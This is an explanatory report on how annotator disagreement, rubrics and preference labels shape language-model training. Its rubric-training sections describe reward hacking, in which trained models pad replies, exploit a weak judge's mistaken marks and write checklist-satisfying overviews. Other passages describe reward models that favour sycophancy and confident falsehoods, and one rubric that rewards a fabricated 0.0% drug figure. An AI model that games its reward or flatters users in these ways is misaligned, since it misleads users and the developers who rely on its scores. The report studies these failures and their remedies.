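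| Annotators' role | Example from Coyne | What disagreement means | How to merge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misjudged what the developer wants | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | Is the medication dose correct? | Someone is wrong | Majority vote may be enough |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | The community is divided | Keep the percentages |
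| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Voters want different things | Use a rule people can accept as fair |

Majority votes can work well for questions of fact, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, a 70 to 30 split is the answer, and a majority vote discards it.

Developers have used annotators in different roles, sometimes within one project. The researchers behind OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT method wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and preferred annotators who agreed with them, which fits the role of extension. But they also tested whether annotators could recognize speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which only makes sense if the annotators know something the researchers don't. In the same year, Anthropic let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless"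 as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence.

Agreement is a useful check when annotators judge on the developer's behalf or report facts. It makes little sense as a test of annotators chosen to represent a divided public, and removing those who disagree would defeat the purpose of choosing such a group.

Few annotation projects could claim real authority, which Coyne argues would require a random or representative group and a developer who agrees to accept its decisions. Three psychiatrists are not such a group, so their ratings are better treated as evidence. Some of their dispute might have a factual answer, since researchers could test whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI reduces overreliance or drives isolated people away. The results wouldn't settle how to weigh those harms, but they might narrow the disagreement between A and C.

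A developer can also misrepresent the role its annotators played. If a company selects annotators who agree with its staff and then says the public chose its chatbot's behavior, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide. Coyne considers this one of the more serious forms of inconsistency.

### Should developers keep every label?

Perspectivists want developers to keep every annotator's label instead of reducing them to one supposedly correct answer. Federico Cabitza and colleagues argued for this in 2023, treating disagreement as information. Developers can then train a model on the percentages, so that a post which 60% of annotators call hateful has a target of 0.6 instead of "hateful". They can also predict each annotator's answer separately, or group annotators who tend to agree. Jafari and colleagues suggest having experts state their clinical outlook before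 they start rating, so that each rating comes with some explanation of the standard behind it.

The usual defense of merging labels is that a deployed system has to settle on one action. A social media company must either remove a post or leave it up, and it needs a model that applies its policy consistently. Shirali and colleagues add that one behavior for everyone may be better where truth or safety matters more than personal taste, and that developers often don't know which kind of user they are dealing with. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues developed a method called jury learning, which lets a developer choose which kinds of annotators decide a case and in what proportion. They also concede that "we have to make a choice", because no classifier can please everyone.

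This objection is right that keeping the labels doesn't make the conflict disappear, but it is a weaker argument against keeping them, because the labels make it easier to choose well. Someone who has only the average of 3 has no basis for choosing between the two replies at the start of this section. With the separate ratings, a developer worried about danger can choose the reply rated 3, 3 and 3, while one looking for an unusual joke might try the reply that got a 7.

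Knowing who made each comparison also matters for choosing a fair rule. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 2 points, and another prefers B to A by 1 point. A developer wants to protect whoever is worse off, so it picks the reply whose lowest score is highest. But comparisons reveal only the difference between two scores, so both of these sets of scores fit the data:

| | First person | Second person | Lowest score | Average |
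|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: A | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First set: B | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Second set: A | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Second set: B | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |

The rule picks B with the first set and A with the second, while the average picks A both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only averages and other weighted sums avoid this problem, and they recommend the plain average across types of users. This average still assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and it can't be calculated exactly from anonymous comparisons alone. The researchers show that even a second comparison from the same annotator allows an approximate correction, but developers can't make it if they have deleted the annotator IDs.

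A chatbot also has more options than a moderator who must remove a post or leave it up. It could mention the Pell Grant to everyone in one sentence, or ask whether the user needs financial aid. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, object that averaging serves some subgroups poorly, and adapt the reward model to different users instead. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for behaviors that can't be improved for one group without making them worse for another. Several behaviors may pass that test, so the developer would still have to choose among them.

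Keeping separate labels costs little once a developer has collected them, but collecting several per item is expensive, so it makes most sense for items where merging them wrongly could hurt someone. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behavior. If three psychiatrists rate a reply to a suicidal user 4, 4 and 1, the developer should find out why one of them gave it a 1 before training a model to treat it as a 3.

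## What does a model learn when it is trained on rubric scores or preference labels?

A score that leaves out some aspect of quality can still rank ordinary replies correctly. The omission can do much more damage in training, because training changes the replies.

Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each useful fact in a reply and ignores length. Readers tire of long replies, so the real value of a reply with n facts is n − n²/20:

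| Facts in the reply | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Real value | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 0 |

The rubric correctly ranks replies with 2 to 8 facts, so a developer who only measures replies in that range will see no errors. But a model trained on this rubric gets a higher score for every fact it adds. Once it lists 20, its replies score very high even though they have no value.

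Training can also magnify small differences in score. Most of the rubric experiments below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to each prompt, often 16. Training then makes each reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 15 replies score 0.60 and one scores 0.62 because it ends by telling the user to see a doctor. That reply's advantage is about 3.9, and it would be the same if the reply had scored 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A trivial point can therefore influence the model as much as an important one if it is the only thing that separates their scores.

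### What do preference labels reward besides quality?

The length bias in preference labels can be tiny. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen replies averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, and length alone barely helped predict which reply had won. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length bias in the data. A model that is rewarded slightly for each additional sentence can learn to write much longer replies.

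Annotators also reward a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them by language models. A second group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

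The crowd workers may have missed many of those errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowd workers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This may be because training on preferences teaches assertiveness, but the models also differed in other ways.

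Recent reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a public ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, although a hedge would at least give a user a reason to check.

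Their results for length were less predictable. They compared wrong solutions to school math problems with correct ones in a short version (about 170 words) and a padded version (about 480). An older reward model scored the padded solutions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected the training data to prevent this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that if a developer stops rewarding length, training is most likely to push the model toward agreeing with users and sounding confident instead.

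The bias toward agreeing with the user is probably the hardest of these to remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if annotators favor replies that affirm their own views, the reward model will score agreement higher even with unlimited data. Training the language model on those scores then amplifies the bias. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by finding a matching direction in the reward model's internal activity and removing it, but sycophancy was harder to correct with this simple method.

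A developer who looks only at the labels may not notice the problem, because they record which reply won but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) therefore builds its reward model from rubric items, each with a weight that anyone can read. It fitted one such model to preferences that Google's Gemma expressed while following Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty, and models trained with the penalty were less influenced by users' stated opinions.

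Leaving information out of a rubric can also be useful. *From Constitutions to Control* notes that a reward model has less capacity to learn a bias, such as gender discrimination, if the bias depends on information that the rubric doesn't represent.

### How much do rubrics improve training?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical prompts. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, usually after reading a reference answer. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then read the whole rubric and gave each reply a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers trained other versions on ratings given without a rubric. They tested all versions on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that they had kept out of training:

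| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings by a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, the best rubrics beat plain ratings by 12 points. Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those points, leaving 4.2 for the rubric itself. HealthBench also favored rubric training because it grades replies with rubrics of the same kind. The improvement was smaller on a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method beat plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

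When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about errors to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that these model-written criteria may have been too vague to help, because a model has trouble predicting which errors will be common or serious.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used rubrics to follow instructions better. A large model read several replies of varying quality to each of 130,000 real user requests and listed the ways a reply could fail. It then scored new replies on each item, with small programs checking things such as letter counts. The table compares the resulting model with versions trained on the same large model's overall scores and on Skywork, a leading reward model:

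| Test | Before training | Overall scores | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. But the first three tests measure whether a reply meets specific requirements, which is what a checklist rewards. Skywork did better on the last two, which compare whole replies, though its lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 after a correction for length. The paper's title is too broad, since each kind of feedback did best on tests that resembled it.

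In early runs, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview satisfied the checklist. The researchers then added an item to every checklist requiring the reply to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

### What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

A model can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge gives it points it hasn't earned, or if the rubric omits something important. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the replies but had no influence on training.

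Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three panel models rejected it:

| Training judge | Subject | Wrong marks among new ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed at 15–21% |
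| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed at 19–28% |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the model mostly learned late in training to get marks it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the judge's scores kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.6%. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much.

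The wrong marks fell into three types, all about equally common. When a judge grades a reply to a stroke patient's family, for example, it may give full credit for "says to call an ambulance and explains why" when the reply gives no explanation. It may read "strokes are dangerous" as advice to call an ambulance. Or it may accept any discussion of stroke treatment when the criterion asks for a specific fact about it. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

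### What happens when the rubric has gaps?

Even perfect marking can't correct a gap in the rubric. To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare replies from the original model and the medical model trained with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

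| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's replies were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086, and contained more false claims. The rubrics did little to discourage this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content accounted for only 8.6%.

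Training mainly improved what the rubrics rewarded. After training, replies met 42.5% of presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of criteria for avoiding problems, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a standard line about seeing a doctor is easy to add to any reply.

Rubrics probably lean this way because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

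This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics that put more weight on errors, so they can't say how much that would help, and they ran each setting only once. The same medical model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24, but that result only shows how the model handles different questions. It doesn't show what the model would have learned from training on HealthBench's more balanced rubrics.

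The preference for the original model also comes entirely from a panel of other language models. The panel agreed reasonably well with human experts on individual criteria, but nobody checked its overall preferences against people's. Even when it judged "without the rubrics", its instructions listed the five qualities in the table and told it to pay special attention to false claims. A judge told to look for padding and errors will naturally find more fault with long replies.

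Other judges can reach very different conclusions about the same change. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from before and after rubric training, without a rubric. Both preferred the earlier medical answers, but on science, one judge preferred the earlier answers in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. For creative and other writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the later answers. The case against rubric training is therefore strongest in medicine.

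### Can a rubric reward a false answer?

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong, which is most likely when the honest answer is that nobody knows. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. One of them, Claude Opus 5, then read each rubric, including its own, and tried to write a high-scoring answer, honest or not.

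One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage and without hedging. The documents reported no trials testing whether it prevents infection, and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials had taken place. Another criterion gave 15 points for avoiding uncertain language.

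A false answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36. A model trained on this rubric would learn to treat a lack of evidence for a benefit as evidence that there is no benefit. The reward models that penalized "I'm not entirely sure" have a similar fault, but here anyone can find the faulty criterion by reading the rubric.

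A dishonest answer matched or beat the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks selected for being especially difficult, the rubrics failed between 36% and 98% of the time. Rubrics written to match a prepared account of what the evidence allows never failed on these tasks, but this result is weaker evidence than it appears because the checking model used the same account to decide which answers were dishonest. Telling the rubric writers to guard against unsupported claims did not solve the problem.

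The percentages depend heavily on how the answers are checked. When Qin and colleagues had a model check the same set of 45 rubrics and answers for dishonesty in three different ways, the failure rates were 33%, 76% and 67%. They also didn't train any models. A deliberate attack shows that a weakness exists, but ordinary training might take longer to find it or never do so.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

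*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on adding up points rather than on gaps in the rubric. Its remedy, protocol-level rubrics, is the grouping described earlier, in which a group of criteria earns points only if the reply meets all of them. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded the results in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly:

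| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Protocol-level groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum of rubric points raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", this model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. The model trained on protocol-level groups wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

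Grouping the criteria recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Since the criteria stayed the same, this supports the claim that adding up scores is part of the problem. But more than 60% of the loss remained, so gaps in the criteria may well matter too. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score, as Gunjal and colleagues did, worked just as well in medicine and requires no regrouping. In science, however, grouping recovered 7.5 points and the single score at most 3.2.

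In medicine, the model did better still with a much simpler method, which was training it to imitate example answers that came with the rubric dataset. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score to 35.1, but the model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam and 5.1 on a difficult science test. Even so, a developer who has good example answers should try imitation before using a rubric as a reward.

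Another remedy, rubric dropout, is meant to keep a model from relying on any one criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignored 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They ignored the same criteria for every reply to a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. Suppose a model learns to open every reply with a bulleted summary because many rubrics have a criterion for being well organized. If that criterion counts only half the time, the habit is rewarded less reliably.

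They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its replies every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores with and without dropout at 50%:

| Test | Dropout | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | no | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | yes | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | no | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | yes | 69.8 | 57.4 |

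Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the best score. On both tests, training without dropout and stopping at the right time would have scored higher than the average late in training with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because GPT-4o-mini's scores keep rising and a judge like Claude costs about 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when to stop training without a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write replies, and calculate how likely it would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main training runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers could combine this check with dropout, though neither paper tested the combination.

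Dropout works less well when several criteria ask for nearly the same thing. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved Claude's scores further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies had the opposite effect, and late in training the model scored lower on HealthBench-Hard (27.0) than it did with ordinary training.

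Ignoring some criteria doesn't supply missing ones, but developers can add those by revising the rubrics during training, much as human graders revise their criteria while reading. In 2025, MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues proposed drawing new criteria from comparisons between pairs of replies as training goes on. If the model starts putting pages of background before its advice to see a doctor, a comparison with an earlier reply could reveal the problem, and a new criterion could penalize it. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing such revisions, along with more criteria about errors, but they haven't measured whether either would stop the trained model from losing to the original.

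## Can comments, reasons and other richer feedback keep what templates lose?

A developer can ask annotators for feedback that the template has no room for, such as a second kind of score or open comments, instead of revising the rubric. The developer then needs a way to use that feedback to change the model, and much of the information can be lost at that step.

### Ratings and comparisons together

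A comparison can't show that both replies are dangerous, and a rating can't separate two replies that both get a 5. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine them by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with the scores in suitable units, ratings follow the same pattern:

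P(thumbs-up for B) = σ(r(B) − neutral level)

The method fits the hidden scores and the neutral level together. If A scores −2, B scores −1 and the neutral level is 0, people prefer B to A 73% of the time but give B a thumbs-up only 27% of the time. The combined data show that B is better than A but that both replies are bad.

Combining the formats doesn't always give more accurate scores for the same money. Fageot and colleagues simulated judgments of 100 items with known true scores. When they picked items at random and weighted them all equally, using both formats did no better than comparisons alone. Using both did better when they gave the best items the most weight and used early ratings to decide which items to compare. In one such test, a comparison cost as much as eight ratings. With the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores, weighted toward the best items, rose from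 about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. But that budget would buy 1,000 ratings of every item, and smaller budgets brought smaller gains.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, simulated a more realistic budget, equal to four ratings per item. Their algorithm chooses each judgment based on the earlier ones, mostly rating items at first and then increasingly comparing those near the cutoff for selection. They measured how far the selected items fell short of the true best ones. With ratings alone, the shortfall was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with this mix of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when each comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When each comparison used as much as three ratings, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mix.

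A mix therefore makes most sense when comparisons are expensive and only the top few items matter, as when a company shortlists models for release. However, neither simulation involved people, and both assume that ratings and comparisons reflect the same hidden score. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment with students gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### Marks on passages

Annotators can show where a reply went wrong by marking the passage. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had crowd workers mark irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information in answers to factual questions. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

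In their example, a user asks whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The reply's first sentence wrongly states that it takes longer, and the second correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and -0.5 for accuracy, the second gets 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole reply gets another 0.3 for completeness. A single score for the whole reply wouldn't show which sentence was false.

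In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues isolated the benefit of knowing where in a text toxicity occurs. They ran the same automatic toxicity detector either once, on the finished text, or after every sentence. Training on the single score lowered the model's average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training on the sentence scores lowered it to 0.081.

The results for factual questions were less decisive. Marking errors in one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers to the same question. When people judged 200 test questions, they preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time; the rest were ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. The advantage in completeness was clearer, at 19.5% to 9.5%.

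The list of error types is also a template, and it can have gaps. When the researchers removed the reward model for irrelevant text, the answers became 76% longer because the language model copied large amounts of its source material.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) turned marked passages into comparisons. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in a reply and ticked reasons from a list. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version counted as better than the one before. This produced 1,303 training pairs from 277 replies. Annotating two replies took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds it took just to pick the better one, presumably because annotators spent most of the time reading.

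In human comparisons, the model trained on these rewrites scored 169 Elo points higher than one trained on ordinary choices, which means winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage could be tiny or very large. Training on only 277 of the rewritten pairs worked almost as well, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the result. But the researchers didn't test rewrites made without human marks, so it's unclear how much the annotators contributed.

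Annotators almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since annotators may leave out flaws they would acknowledge if asked. That is plausible, and easy to check by showing annotators each other's marks.

### Edits and written critiques

An edit gives more information than a mark because it shows what the reply should have looked like. In the wedding example, an editor could add "If the wedding is still weeks away, ask your brother first" to the finished toast. The training data would then include this condition, which no score recorded. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited reply, or use it as the winner in a comparison with the original. An edit still doesn't include the reason for the change, so a model might learn from this one to mention dates everywhere.

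*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia dataset, contains both explanations and edits from more than 7,000 annotators. For each reply, three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences, beginning with a fixed phrase about how helpful it was. Other annotators then edited some of the replies to address these comments. Nvidia trained one model to write comments and another to edit replies based on them. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts a reply, the first comments on it, and the second revises it.

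This raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0. To find out whether the comments mattered, the researchers also trained an editing model that never saw any:

| Editing model (stronger draft model) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with comments | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Trained without comments | 84.5 | 67.4 |

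The researchers conclude that comments help with difficult prompts but not easy ones. The margin of error on Arena-Hard is about 1.5 points either way, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. In a small test with people, a scaled-up version of the system improved 16 replies, made 7 worse and left 21 about the same.

For each reply, Nvidia also kept only the three comments that agreed most on how helpful it was, because outliers tended to look mistaken. Suppose four annotators call the toast perfectly helpful, and a fifth calls it only slightly helpful because the user never gave a date. The filter would delete the only comment that mentions the problem. Averaging scores hides a minority's objection, but filtering comments this way also removes the reason for it.

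Critiques can also train the reward model. Some reward models write a critique of two replies before naming the winner, and developers usually reward them only for naming the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that this lets a model pick the right reply for a wrong reason. In their example, a reward model prefers one account of the French Revolution for its structure and calls both accounts factually correct, while the human annotator preferred it because the other contained errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it picked the right reply, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. However, the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one, so some of the flawed critiques may have given good reasons that the annotator hadn't mentioned.

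Their remedy is to give the model a bonus when its critique matches the human's. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points of both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the human made with the share of the human's points that the model made. If the human makes two points and the model makes three, with one in common, the shares are 1/3 and 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4. This is too low for the bonus, which requires a score above 0.5. Training with the bonus produced better reward models than training on the verdicts alone. But each human critique affects training only by determining whether the model gets the bonus, and the score is the same whether the point in common was the dangerous error or a complaint about style.

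Developers can keep more of the text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that range from reducing a judgment to one number to training a model on the prompt, the full critique and the revised reply together. A model trained on all of this text may learn to obey critiques even when they are wrong. In a method from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers, reads a comment, and answers again. It also critiques its first answer and revises it accordingly. The model reads the comment as text, but its use of the comment is still judged by a number, which combines the scores of all three answers.

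### Correcting the model's guesses

Annotators can also check what a model has inferred from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films.

Two films differ in many ways, so we learn little from a single choice about what the person cared about. The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions for each topic. For films, these included emotional depth, humor and suspense. The model also scored the options on each dimension, so the researchers could describe a choice by ten named differences instead of the thousands of numbers in a language model's representation of the text.

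Each participant made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, the other two groups saw three guesses in plain language, for example that they love emotional depth. People in one of these groups could confirm or remove each guess, and those in the other could move it along five steps from "skip" to "love". The method averages the corrected values for each dimension and pulls the person's estimated preferences toward them:

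total error = error in predicting choices + μ/2 × (distance from corrected values)² + penalty for extreme preferences

A larger μ gives the corrections more influence relative to the choices. To measure accuracy, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted each choice from the person's other choices. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
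| Adding confirmed and removed guesses | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding guesses moved along five steps | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from using sensible dimensions instead of random ones, without any corrections. Random dimensions are an easy baseline to beat, and ten dimensions picked by a standard statistical method predicted film choices about as well as the sensible ones. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices, which is useful for a developer who can ask each person only a few questions.

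Confirming and removing guesses about films did not improve the predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste. People can therefore approve of a description of their preferences that doesn't predict their choices any better. A developer who tests such a system only by asking users whether it understands them could easily be misled.

The method recovers some of the missing reasons, but its ten dimensions are another template. Participants couldn't add a reason of their own or say that they like suspense only when they aren't watching alone. The researchers also built 15 dimensions for chatbot replies, including conciseness and clarity. These captured only 6% of the variation between replies, compared with about 15% for the films and dilemmas, and nobody tested them with people.

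### Comments in a person's own words

Conditions are easiest to keep when people can simply state them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with paralysis how a robot should behave while it fetches things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it is doing. Everyone used three methods in varying order:

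| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | all |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (time limit) | about 41 of 153 |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | all |

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of options, and 18 options make 153 pairs. At the participants' pace, comparing every pair would have taken nearly two hours. Their comments averaged 73 words, ranging from 4 to 226, and they found commenting much less tiring than comparing.

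A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted each person's comments into categories from occupational therapy and wrote rules with a default, exceptions and reasons. One rule keeps the robot at a medium distance by default, but farther away when it approaches from the user's side, because having it there made the user uncomfortable. Gemini turned the rules into decision trees that a robot could follow. GPT-5.1 checked that every branch led to a valid setting, and occupational therapists judged the results safe and true to the participants' preferences.

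A decision tree can show that a preference depends on a condition, which no single score can, and a user or therapist can read the tree and object to it. But it works here because the robot has only a few settings. Nobody could write a tree for everything a chatbot might say. The study also compared comments with an especially slow form of pairwise comparison. Methods that pick only the most informative pairs need fewer comparisons. The questionnaire was faster than the comments and about as easy.

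Chatbot users often comment without being asked, by complaining about a reply or rephrasing a question. *WildReward* learns from such conversations but reduces users' reactions to four levels. A back-and-forth exchange can work better than a form or a comment because someone can ask a question, such as "When is the wedding?", before giving a verdict.

### Does giving reasons change the preference?

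In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to poor. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half answered questions about an unrelated subject. The ratings from students who gave reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students' ratings.

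Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. A student might mark a jam down for being lumpy, even though the lumps hadn't affected how much they enjoyed it. An annotator who has to explain a preference could likewise settle on length or formatting because those are easy to describe.

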